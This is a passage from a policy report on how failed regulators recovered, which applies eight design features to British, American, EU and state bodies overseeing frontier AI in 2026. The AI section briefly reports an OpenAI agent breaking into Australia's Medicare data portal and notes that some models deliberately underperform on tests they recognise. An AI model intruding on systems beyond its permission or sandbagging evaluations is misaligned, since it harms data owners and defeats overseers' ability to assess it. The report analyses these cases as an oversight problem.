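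Birch and van Ham (2017) studied 1,047 elections between 1990 and 2012 and found that strong courts, media or civil society can partly make up for a weak electoral authority. They measured election quality rather than public trust, but their finding is a good argument for several safeguards that do not all depend on the same politicians.

### Verdict on Mexico and Kenya

Mexico's performance has improved greatly since 1988. The institute has since run three presidential elections in which the governing party lost power, in 2000, 2012 and 2018. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, still praised the INE's resilience in April. The allegations about contracts are serious, but they concern money, and nobody has shown that they affected a count. Kenya's performance has improved less steadily. The 2022 count was far more open than the 2007 one, but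 the IEBC had failed badly in between, and it then could not carry out some of its basic duties because it lacked commissioners.

Mexico's electoral institute gained real independence in 1996 and has lost part of it since 2023, mainly through appointments. Kenya's IEBC has at times resisted pressure, but its commissioners have so often split or left under political deals that its independence is doubtful.

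About half of Mexicans trust the INE, a high share for Latin America, but government supporters trust it far more than their opponents do. Kenya's interim commission won back public trust for a few years, until its successor, the IEBC, lost it.

Mexico's recovery has lasted about three decades, longer than most of the others so far. Much of the electoral system introduced in 1996 still works, but its protection against a single dominant coalition did not last. Kenya's recovery has not been durable, because some or all of its election commissioners have left after nearly every general election since 2007.

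## Which design features went with recovery

Kenya had a thorough outside inquiry after its disputed 2007 election, but its electoral commission did not win lasting trust. Mexico never established the true result of its 1988 election, yet its new electoral authority ran credible elections for decades. An inquiry is therefore neither enough for recovery nor always necessary. Some of the other design features are more closely associated with recovery.

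### Fourteen bodies compared

The table lists the bodies roughly in order from the fullest recovery to the clearest failure, with the eight design features on the left and the four measures of recovery on the right. "Part" means a body has a feature in a weak or incomplete form, and "lost" means it had the feature but no longer has it in practice. A dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

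| Body | Inquiry | Separation | Leaders | Funding | Expertise | Openness | Powers used | Review | Performance | Independence | Trust | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Standards Agency (UK) | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Mixed | Good | Good | Good |
| FINRA (US) | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Good | – | Good |
| Electoral institute (Mexico) | No | Yes | Lost | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
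| Nuclear Regulation Authority (Japan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Good | – | Good |
| Financial regulators since 2013 (UK) | Part | Part | – | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | – | Mixed | Mixed | – | Good |
| Financial authorities (EU) | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Medicines agency (France) | Yes | – | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Mixed | Good | – | Good |
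| FAA (US) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Part | – | Yes | Part | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | – |
| FDA (US) | Part | – | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Federal Reserve, as bank supervisor (US) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | – | Mixed | Mixed | – | Mixed |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | – | – | Lost | Lost | – | – | Lost | – | Mixed | Poor | – | Poor |
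| Offshore drilling safety bureau (US) | Yes | Lost | No | – | – | – | – | – | – | Poor | – | Poor |
| Electoral commission (Kenya) | Yes | – | No | – | Part | Yes | Part | – | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (US) | – | – | – | No | Yes | – | No | – | Poor | Poor | – | Poor |

Each rating reduces a long history to a single word, and another reader might reasonably change several. About a third of the feature cells are blank, and more than half of the blanks are for the last five bodies, so there is less evidence about the failures than the successes.

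The fourteen bodies differ little in performance, because most improved their work and then made another serious mistake. They differ much more in independence and durability, so the ranking below is based mainly on those two measures. There is no usable evidence on trust for eight of the bodies.

### Powers, separation and protected leaders

Whether a body used its powers separates the recoveries from the failures better than any other feature. The four bodies with a "yes" in that column are all in the upper part of the table. Having powers on paper matters less, since France's old medicines agency and the Office of Thrift Supervision both had powers that they failed to use in time.

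This finding is partly circular, however, because a regulator that refuses a licence or limits a factory's output is already showing independence, which is one of the measures of recovery. Legislators also cannot make officials use the powers they are granted. It is therefore safer to treat the use of powers as an early sign of recovery than as a design feature that produces it.

Recovery also went with separating regulation from promotion. The regulators of food, nuclear power, stockbroking and Mexican elections each had a direct conflict of interest, and each recovery involved removing it. Separation looks necessary where such a conflict helped to cause the failure. But it isn't sufficient on its own, since Congress had largely removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation more than 20 years before the 737 MAX crashes.

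Research on a larger number of agencies supports the same conclusion. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews studies of how governments organise their regulators. American regulators that also run other kinds of programme are worse on average at meeting their goals, and their staff are less sure how their jobs relate to the agency's priorities.

Carrigan and Poole doubt that this explains the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The old drilling agency's revenue collectors and offshore regulators already worked in separate divisions with little contact, and before the explosion, reformers wanted them to cooperate more. But this argument is about revenue collection, whereas federal investigators in 2011 objected to combining safety regulation with leasing.

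Whether an institution's leaders are protected from political pressure predicts its durability better than its performance. Kenya's commissioners repeatedly left under political pressure, and the American consumer bureau lost most of its power after the president gained the right to dismiss its director. The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection, but its supervisors were still complacent and acted too slowly on Silicon Valley Bank.

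The effect of legal protection also depends on politics. Carrigan and Poole describe research showing that in developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors is a better guide to independence than the law is. They also discuss "veto players", the people or institutions whose agreement any change requires. An agency surrounded by many veto players can be fairly independent even without special legal protection, because no single politician can control it. Conversely, Mexico's electoral institute kept its legal protections but lost much of their benefit once a single coalition dominated Congress.

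### Features that work only in combination

Bad funding arrangements hurt regulators more than good ones help them. Industry fees weakened the Office of Thrift Supervision but not FINRA, whose members mostly cannot switch regulators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is also funded by industry fees, and it still mishandled London Capital & Finance. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that industry fees cause capture. They add that the American drilling agency's fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so it stood to earn more by refusing permission to drill. Whether a company can punish the regulator by withholding money matters more than where the money comes from.

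Some regulators that recovered had expert staff, but so did some that failed. The thrift office had able examiners, but its managers were reluctant to act on their findings. Japan's nuclear regulator was willing to act but relied on the company's data. Expertise seems to help when a regulator also has its own data and managers who will use the results. The drug agencies came closest to this when they began to search patients' records themselves.

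Openness has a similar weakness. It is most useful when outsiders can check a decision as well as watch it being made. Kenya's published polling-station forms made such checks possible, but Japan's public meetings did not.

Scheduled outside review has the least evidence in its favor. It helped Japan strengthen its nuclear inspections but missed the manipulation at Hamaoka, and in Britain it gave false reassurance shortly before the run on Northern Rock.

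### Inquiries and new names

Outside inquiries rank last because almost every oversight body had one, including those that failed. They may still be useful. The SEC's investigation of the stockbrokers' regulator led to binding commitments, but only because the SEC had legal powers that most inquiries lack.

A new name is an even poorer guide to whether an institution recovered. The bodies that replaced the food and nuclear regulators did fairly well, but those that replaced Kenya's electoral commission and America's thrift regulator did less well. FINRA's predecessor recovered under its old name, and the FAA has partly done so. Replacement helped when it changed who funded the regulator or its legal duties. Otherwise the new body tended to inherit the old one's staff and problems.

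### Studies of many regulators

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) examined competition authorities, which act against cartels and monopolies, in 30 mostly rich countries between 2005 and 2014. This is a far larger group of bodies than a set of scandals could cover. The study scored each authority's legal independence from politicians and compared the scores with annual star ratings from Global Competition Review, a specialist publication.

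More independent authorities received better ratings, as did those with more staff, wider legal powers or a more effective civil service around them. The number of years since a country had set up a separate authority made no detectable difference. Only about one in seven invited experts replied, and the ratings rely heavily on lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities. They may know the work well, but they may also value qualities that matter little to the public.

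The evidence from banking depends less on opinion. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) noted that governments had made financial regulators more independent since the 2008 crisis without clear evidence that this made banking more stable. The initial sample was 43 countries, and *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports results for 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. The index of independence covers how a supervisor's head is appointed and dismissed, how separate the supervisor is from government, how freely it can set technical rules and how much politicians control its budget.

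On average, a one-unit rise in the index goes with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of a bank's loans that borrowers are failing to repay. The link holds in rich and emerging economies, and is stronger where the central bank is the supervisor. Sowerbutts works for the Bank of England, a central bank that supervises banks, but she acknowledges the main limit, which is that systemic crises are too rare to test whether independence prevents them. Bad loans are a useful measure of routine supervision, but a regulator could keep them low for years and still miss the danger that brings down the system.

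The European Union offers a particularly good comparison because national agencies with very different degrees of independence enforce the same competition law, so differences in their results are unlikely to come from the legislation. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) describes one such study, whose conclusion is in the title. Carrigan and Poole cite research in which the more independent of these agencies investigated and punished more cases. Both findings can be true, since a large number of cases can mean either that an agency is vigilant or that it fails to deter companies from breaking the law.

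Most of this research measures how independent regulators are in law. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) conclude that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent of politicians or industry in practice. The cases support this conclusion. Britain's food agency has resisted farming interests even though ministers appoint its board, and Kenya's commissioners often left early despite constitutional protection.

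### Independence and accountability

Making a regulator more independent can make it harder to correct. Protections against improper political interference also reduce politicians' ability to step in for good reasons, and a regulator that answers to nobody may come to favour the industry it deals with every day. But if the industry has already won over the politicians, independence protects the public from both.

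Independence and accountability conflict less if accountability means explaining decisions afterwards instead of seeking approval beforehand. A legislature can question a regulator about a licence without having any say in who gets it. Among the competition authorities, legal independence and legal accountability to politicians were almost unrelated, so a country can have both.

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* did not find that accountability improved regulators' work. In most of its statistical models, authorities with more duties to report to politicians received lower ratings. These duties were mostly routine, such as submitting annual plans, budgets and reports, and may have added paperwork without much scrutiny. Officials who expect questions from ministers may also start to anticipate what ministers want, which would bring back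 political influence. The negative result was not significant in every model, and because the duties were mostly routine, it is better evidence against routine reporting than against accountability in general.

Landwehr and Wood (2018), in *Reconciling credibility and accountability*, go further and call the choice between independence and accountability false. They describe three expert bodies that survived a crisis by answering their critics in different ways.

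- **Germany's ethics council:** the chancellor set it up by decree in 2001, and critics dismissed it as his rubber stamp. A 2007 law let parliament appoint half its members, and it became one respected voice among several.
- **Britain's parliamentary standards authority:** in 2013 it proposed raising MPs' pay to £74,000. In its online survey, 88 per cent of respondents objected. It consulted again, published its reasons and kept to the figure, which the government accepted in 2015.
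- **Germany's institute for assessing medicines:** drug companies, patients and economists all attacked its methods. The government eventually gave it a narrower task, and the attacks died down.

The ethics council is the best evidence for Landwehr and Wood's argument, because broader appointments addressed the complaint against it. The medicines institute is much weaker evidence, since it survived by giving up the role that had caused the trouble. Landwehr and Wood acknowledge that they chose bodies that had survived their crises, so their cases can't show how often the same methods fail.

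Accountability to several audiences is probably safer than accountability to one minister. FINRA, for example, answers to the SEC and the courts as well as to its own board.

### What experiments show about trust

Experiments can isolate a cause of trust, which the case histories rarely do. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,568 Danes about the country's food, data protection and financial regulators. Each person read two realistic news stories about a failure. In the food story, people fell ill after eating broccoli with too much pesticide; in the data story, hackers stole personal information from an unsecured hospital server; and in the finance story, a faulty bank computer overcharged customers.

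The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of five replies from the regulator, or no reply as a control. The regulator refused to comment, blamed a lack of resources (an excuse), said it had worked within acceptable standards (a justification), apologised, or accepted responsibility and said it had assigned more staff (a promise). Everyone then rated the regulator's ability, goodwill and integrity on a seven-point scale. The table combines the replies that only admitted the problem (the excuse and the justification) and those that accepted responsibility (the apology and the promise).

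| Story | Control group | Refused to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, rules too lax | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection, rules too lax | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, rules too lax | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Finance, rules too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

After lax regulation, the justification and the promise of action worked best. The justification did better than silence in the food and finance stories, and the promise did better than silence in the data and finance stories. Accepting responsibility had no clear advantage over admitting the problem. When the finance regulator had been too strict, none of the replies made a significant difference.

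Accepting responsibility did significantly better than no reply (the control) only in the data story. In the food and finance stories, a good reply may mainly avoid the harm of visibly refusing to give one. The experiment also did not measure trust before people read the story, so it cannot show how much trust a reply restored. Danes trust their government more than most people do, so the results may not hold in other countries.

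The success of the justification is slightly worrying because a regulator that says it met acceptable standards has not promised to change anything, and a captured regulator could say the same. Good communication can therefore raise trust without making the regulator more trustworthy.

In *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a regulator's performance rather than its words. They asked 752 politicians, officials, company managers and others involved in regulation in six European countries to judge a fictional energy regulator. In the scenario, an independent committee criticised the regulator's recruitment, its purchasing and the quality of its decisions, then returned a few years later and found either improvement or none.

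In the experiment, respondents' trust averaged 6.32 on an eleven-point scale when the regulator had improved and 5.18 when it had not. Whether the regulator was a national or a European body made no significant difference. This is encouraging for reformers, but respondents learned about the improvement from a committee they had no reason to doubt, whereas real regulators have to convince people that they have improved. Both groups also read about a second review, so the experiment does not show whether being reviewed itself raises trust.

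These specialists may also differ from the public. In the TiGRE project, a nine-country study of trust in regulation, another experiment found no consistent link between how harshly a regulator enforces its rules and how much citizens trust it. Using its powers may therefore help a regulator recover its independence without increasing public trust in it.

More trust is not always better, either. *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance* (Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino, 2023) summarises TiGRE's surveys of people who work in or with regulation. Many respondents had high trust in their national regulator but also watched it closely for actions that might harm them. Those who did both tended to think that regulation worked well. Foreign aviation authorities now treat the FAA similarly, building on its work but running their own tests.

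Highly watchful people tended to be less accepting of how regulators make decisions. The same people rated both their own attitudes and the system's performance, so the surveys cannot show that watchfulness improves regulation. Maggetti and colleagues warn that blind trust may lead to capture. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also acknowledge that their generally favourable results may hold only in "fair-weather" conditions.

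### Why "predicted" is too strong

A feature predicts recovery if someone who knew about it beforehand could have forecast the outcome better than someone who did not. The case histories cannot meet that standard. With so few cases, even worthless features will sometimes appear to work. Suppose someone compares four recoveries with four failures, and each of eight useless features is present in any body with a probability of one half. A given feature will fit at least seven of the eight outcomes with a probability of 9/256, or about 3.5 per cent. The probability that at least one of the eight features does so is

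1 − (1 − 9/256)⁸ ≈ 25%.

The fourteen bodies are also not independent of one another. Seven are American, and the FDA, the consumer bureau and the offshore regulator all lost independence under the same administration. Their troubles may have more to do with a single change in American politics than with their three different designs.

Hindsight also affects the ratings. At the end of 2024, Japan's nuclear regulator would probably have scored "yes" for expertise, because nobody outside Chubu Electric's circle knew how the company had chosen its data. People study Vioxx and Fukushima because they were disasters, which adds to the problem.

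Institutions also usually make several reforms at once. The stockbrokers' regulator changed its board, its staffing and its surveillance within a few years. Rangoni's three mechanisms of trust repair in European finance overlapped, so his case cannot show whether all three were needed. The SEC's trading rules are a rare exception, because they were introduced in stages that researchers could compare.

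Trust is the hardest outcome to attribute to a regulator's design, because it changes for reasons that have little to do with the regulator. Trust in Britain's food agency fell during a general loss of faith in government, and the gap in trust between supporters of winning and losing candidates in American elections shrank mainly because a different candidate lost.

On this evidence, separating regulation from industry promotion and using regulatory powers went with recovery, and protected leadership went with durability while political power remained divided. The links for the other features are weaker or more conditional. To show that any of these features predicts recovery, researchers would need a full list of regulators that failed in a given period, including the obscure ones. They would have to record each body's features before knowing what happened to it, and follow them all for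 perhaps 15 years. Bodies that enforce the same law with different designs, like Europe's competition agencies, would make the best comparisons. Researchers could start with Japan's nuclear regulator after Hamaoka, Mexico's electoral institute under its next president and the newly merged American drilling regulator, and publish a forecast for each one now.

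## The bodies that oversee frontier AI in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute has spent three years testing frontier models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. The European Union's AI Office has legal power over these companies, but gained its most important powers only in August 2026. In the United States, a small federal testing centre, the White House and a few states share oversight. The older cases can show where these bodies look weak, but not how they would respond to a crisis.

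### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as a research body inside a government department, without an act of Parliament. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security risks, and they could change its aim again just as easily. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors, have no statutory protection from dismissal. The institute's closeness to the centre of government gives it influence but not independence from ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows this closeness, since Leung also advises the government's AI taskforce.

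The AI Security Institute's main strength is expertise. It had a budget of about £66 million in 2025 and employs more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The institute says several of its leaders previously led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A testing body can hardly avoid hiring from the companies it tests, but such ties can produce the shared outlook that Kwak described.

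The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The official reason was to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days. Britain had no legal means of ending the interruption itself.

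That month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four AI companies, then the institute and government officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that the institute is not a regulator. The report lists ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release.

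### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It also tests models under voluntary agreements. It appears to be much smaller than the British institute, since Congress capped its predecessor's funding at $10 million in 2024.

The Trump administration renamed the centre in 2025 and changed its purpose without a vote in Congress. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a shift towards standards and innovation, with testing concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre cannot punish companies or require them to report incidents. Because it has no statute of its own, the commerce secretary can redirect it as easily as the interior secretary merged the offshore drilling bureaus.

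### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in 2024, but the office draws its powers from the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission, working through the office, has been able to demand information and access to a model, order changes to it, and withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the model's maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

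The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on matters other than frontier models. Its director is a Commission official whom the Commission can move to another post. Changing the office's legal duties is harder, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to amend the Act. They can still do this fairly quickly, and in 2026 they revised the timetable for several rules on high-risk uses of AI, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Enforcement also depends on national authorities, so some governments could protect a domestic company, as Germany's regulator did with Wirecard.

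### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowing, which is how the falsified data at Hamaoka came to light. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

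State officials will mostly see documents, because none of these laws gives them a general right to test a model. In California, companies report to the state's emergency services office and the attorney general enforces the law. New York is placing its AI office inside its financial regulator, whose head the governor appoints. Voters elect the attorneys general of all three states, so no governor or president can dismiss them. However, state legislators control their budgets, and Congress could override the laws they enforce.

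The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's 3 per cent limit, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York.

### The eight features

The ratings below use the same terms and symbols as the comparison of older bodies.

| Feature | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | Three states |
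|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inquiry | Part | – | – | – |
| Separation from promotion | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Protected leadership | No | No | No | Part |
| Protected funding | No | No | No | No |
| Own expertise | Yes | Part | Part | – |
| Openness | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Powers that are used | No | No | – | – |
| Scheduled outside review | No | No | Part | – |

The low scores for separation deserve the most attention, given the older failures. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American business, and the EU AI Office also runs programmes to spread AI use. The British institute has no such duty, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British testing firms win business. That would be a milder conflict than promoting AI developers, but it would give the institute an interest in the success of firms whose work it might need to criticise.

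The EU is marked "part" for scheduled review because the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, and the office sits within the Commission.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Much of what outsiders know about misbehavior by AI agents comes from OpenAI. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases involving its own agents by mid-October.

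Neither the British institute nor the American centre could have required OpenAI to report the breach. California's law might not have covered it either, because the law defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or a heightened risk of catastrophe, and this breach had minor effects. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to notify California, not Australia. A reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so it can't correct for poor monitoring.

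### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy summarise the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

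Nguyen and colleagues think the model is reasonable but worry about who pays. They compare it with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. FINRA has thousands of members and can usually afford to lose one. If five AI companies shared the cost equally, each would supply 20 per cent of the body's income, more than Washington Mutual supplied to the Office of Thrift Supervision. As long as membership was voluntary, a company that disliked a finding could leave and stop paying.

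Compulsory membership would remove that threat, but established companies that helped write the tests could then make them expensive for new rivals to pass, the danger that worried Stigler.

### The bills in Congress and the new verification laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it and had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on outside assessors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Legal protection from dismissal for the new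 regulator's leaders would probably not survive a court challenge after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Several state and federal measures would instead use independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set safety criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures and related audit laws.

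| Measure | Status | Checks on AI companies | Who approves the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | None; orders a study of IVOs | – |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Voluntary; pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Compulsory, once a year from 2028 | No approving body named |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
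| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Voluntary | Attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Compulsory, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

A careless company can avoid voluntary checks. Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer by letting a verified company use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. That may attract companies, but it also gives them a reason to look for a lenient verifier. Illinois, by contrast, makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, but nobody is responsible for licensing the auditors.

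### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators with "employee-like" access to models before release. This could solve much of the access problem, because an evaluator inside the company can talk to its staff and inspect systems that outsiders never see. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

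Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes have already begun over what evaluators may publish, and that limited time and information may weaken the evaluators' findings. The companies still control the terms and can withdraw the offer. These evaluators would be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked their own company's aircraft for the FAA, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still soften its conclusions. Some of the four researchers work for organisations that specialise in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how the field develops, but their concern about contracts matches the experience of older industries.

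### Evidence of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Seven mentioned the influence of high-status people and companies, which is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture. The study is a useful record of what informed people feared in 2024, but it does not establish that company pressure changed any particular policy.

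*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to document the problem since then. It lists 27 "mechanisms of capture", ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read the same 100 news articles, marked the mechanisms each article described, and agreed on 249 instances. The most common justification for resisting rules, in 16 per cent of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

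The figure of 249 is weak evidence of how much capture there is. Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool that the researchers had collected while discussing capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters, mostly around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussing their differences, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35.

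Many of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law or complains about unfair rules has not necessarily moved a regulator away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

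Agenda-setting is probably the easiest of these influences to see in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach would fall far below that threshold. A high threshold may be a sensible limit on emergency powers, but if lawmakers applied it to all oversight, it would exclude most incidents so far.

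### Misuse by governments

A government could also misuse an AI oversight body, for instance by delaying the models of a company that had criticised the government. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the Trump administration began deciding in July 2026 which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

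The administration had a plausible security reason, because these models can find weaknesses in computer systems and early access helps defenders fix them. Both this episode and the interruption of British testing show that a government can exert considerable control through requests, without a published rule that a company could challenge in court. Neither shows that officials punished a company or rewarded an ally. Governments would still have this power if they refused to create a regulator. A law that defined when officials may intervene, and let companies appeal, might restrain it better.

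### How AI differs from the earlier sectors

**Speed.** The FAA spent almost a decade reviewing the 737 MAX 7, whereas Hassabis's proposal would give testers up to 30 days. Developers keep changing their models after release, so a test result can soon be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no settled science of testing frontier AI, and that models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests. Mehta notes that some models can deliberately perform worse on tests they recognise. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a pill works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

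**Access.** Japan's nuclear regulator depended on Chubu Electric's data, but it could at least inspect the plant and refuse to let it restart. The British and American testing bodies can't insist on seeing a model at all. The quality of access matters too. Mehta proposes a measure of testing that multiplies each tester's hours by a score for independence and another for access:

testing = Σ (hours × independence × access)

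The access score would be 1 for testers who can examine a model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If the testers were fully independent, 500 hours of testing with questions alone would count the same as 100 hours with full access. These scores are placeholders, but the formula shows why a long list of tests can be misleading.

Companies also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most rules apply only at release. California is a partial exception, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

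**Expertise.** Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them are the companies' own staff or contractors. According to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite, many evaluators share professional circles and views about AI risk with the people they assess. The FDA can recruit from universities and hospitals, but much of the knowledge of how to build and test frontier models exists only inside a few companies, which pay far more than governments do.

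**Secrecy.** An AI tester that discovers how to make a model design a weapon cannot safely publish its evidence, whereas Kenya's electoral commission could publish every polling-station form for anyone to check the total. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would become a prime target for spies. Some secrecy is therefore unavoidable, but a company or government can then more easily hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

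## How the features could be built into AI oversight

A legislature that wants a new frontier AI regulator to survive its first serious mistake would need to include certain provisions in the regulator's founding law. The older cases support many of them. Others, such as access to models that a company uses only internally, have no close precedent and rest on argument.

### The founding law

The law should give the regulator a single aim, protecting the public from serious harm by frontier AI, and should keep the regulator out of any department that promotes business. The law could still require it to consider what its decisions cost companies and users. That would be a weaker duty than that of Britain's financial regulators, which must help their industry compete.

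The law also has to define whom it covers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for regulating companies instead of individual models. A size threshold that covers only the largest models today will soon cover those of much smaller developers. Many thresholds would also have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained their abilities from extra training at a later stage. A law that applies to the company covers all its models, including those it never releases.

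Until 2024, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. The AI Now Institute, a research group, therefore advises Congress to give any new AI agency explicit authority to interpret unclear terms. Otherwise a company could ask a judge to decide, for instance, whether a model used only by its own staff counts as "deployed".

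Britain would also have to decide what to do with its AI Security Institute. Some people want it to become the regulator, while others fear this would damage its working relationship with the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests keeping it as a separate source of expertise that informs an independent regulator. That would preserve the relationship, but the 17 days without access in 2026 showed that the institute cannot rely on goodwill alone. The regulator should therefore have the power to demand access on the institute's behalf.

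### Commissioners

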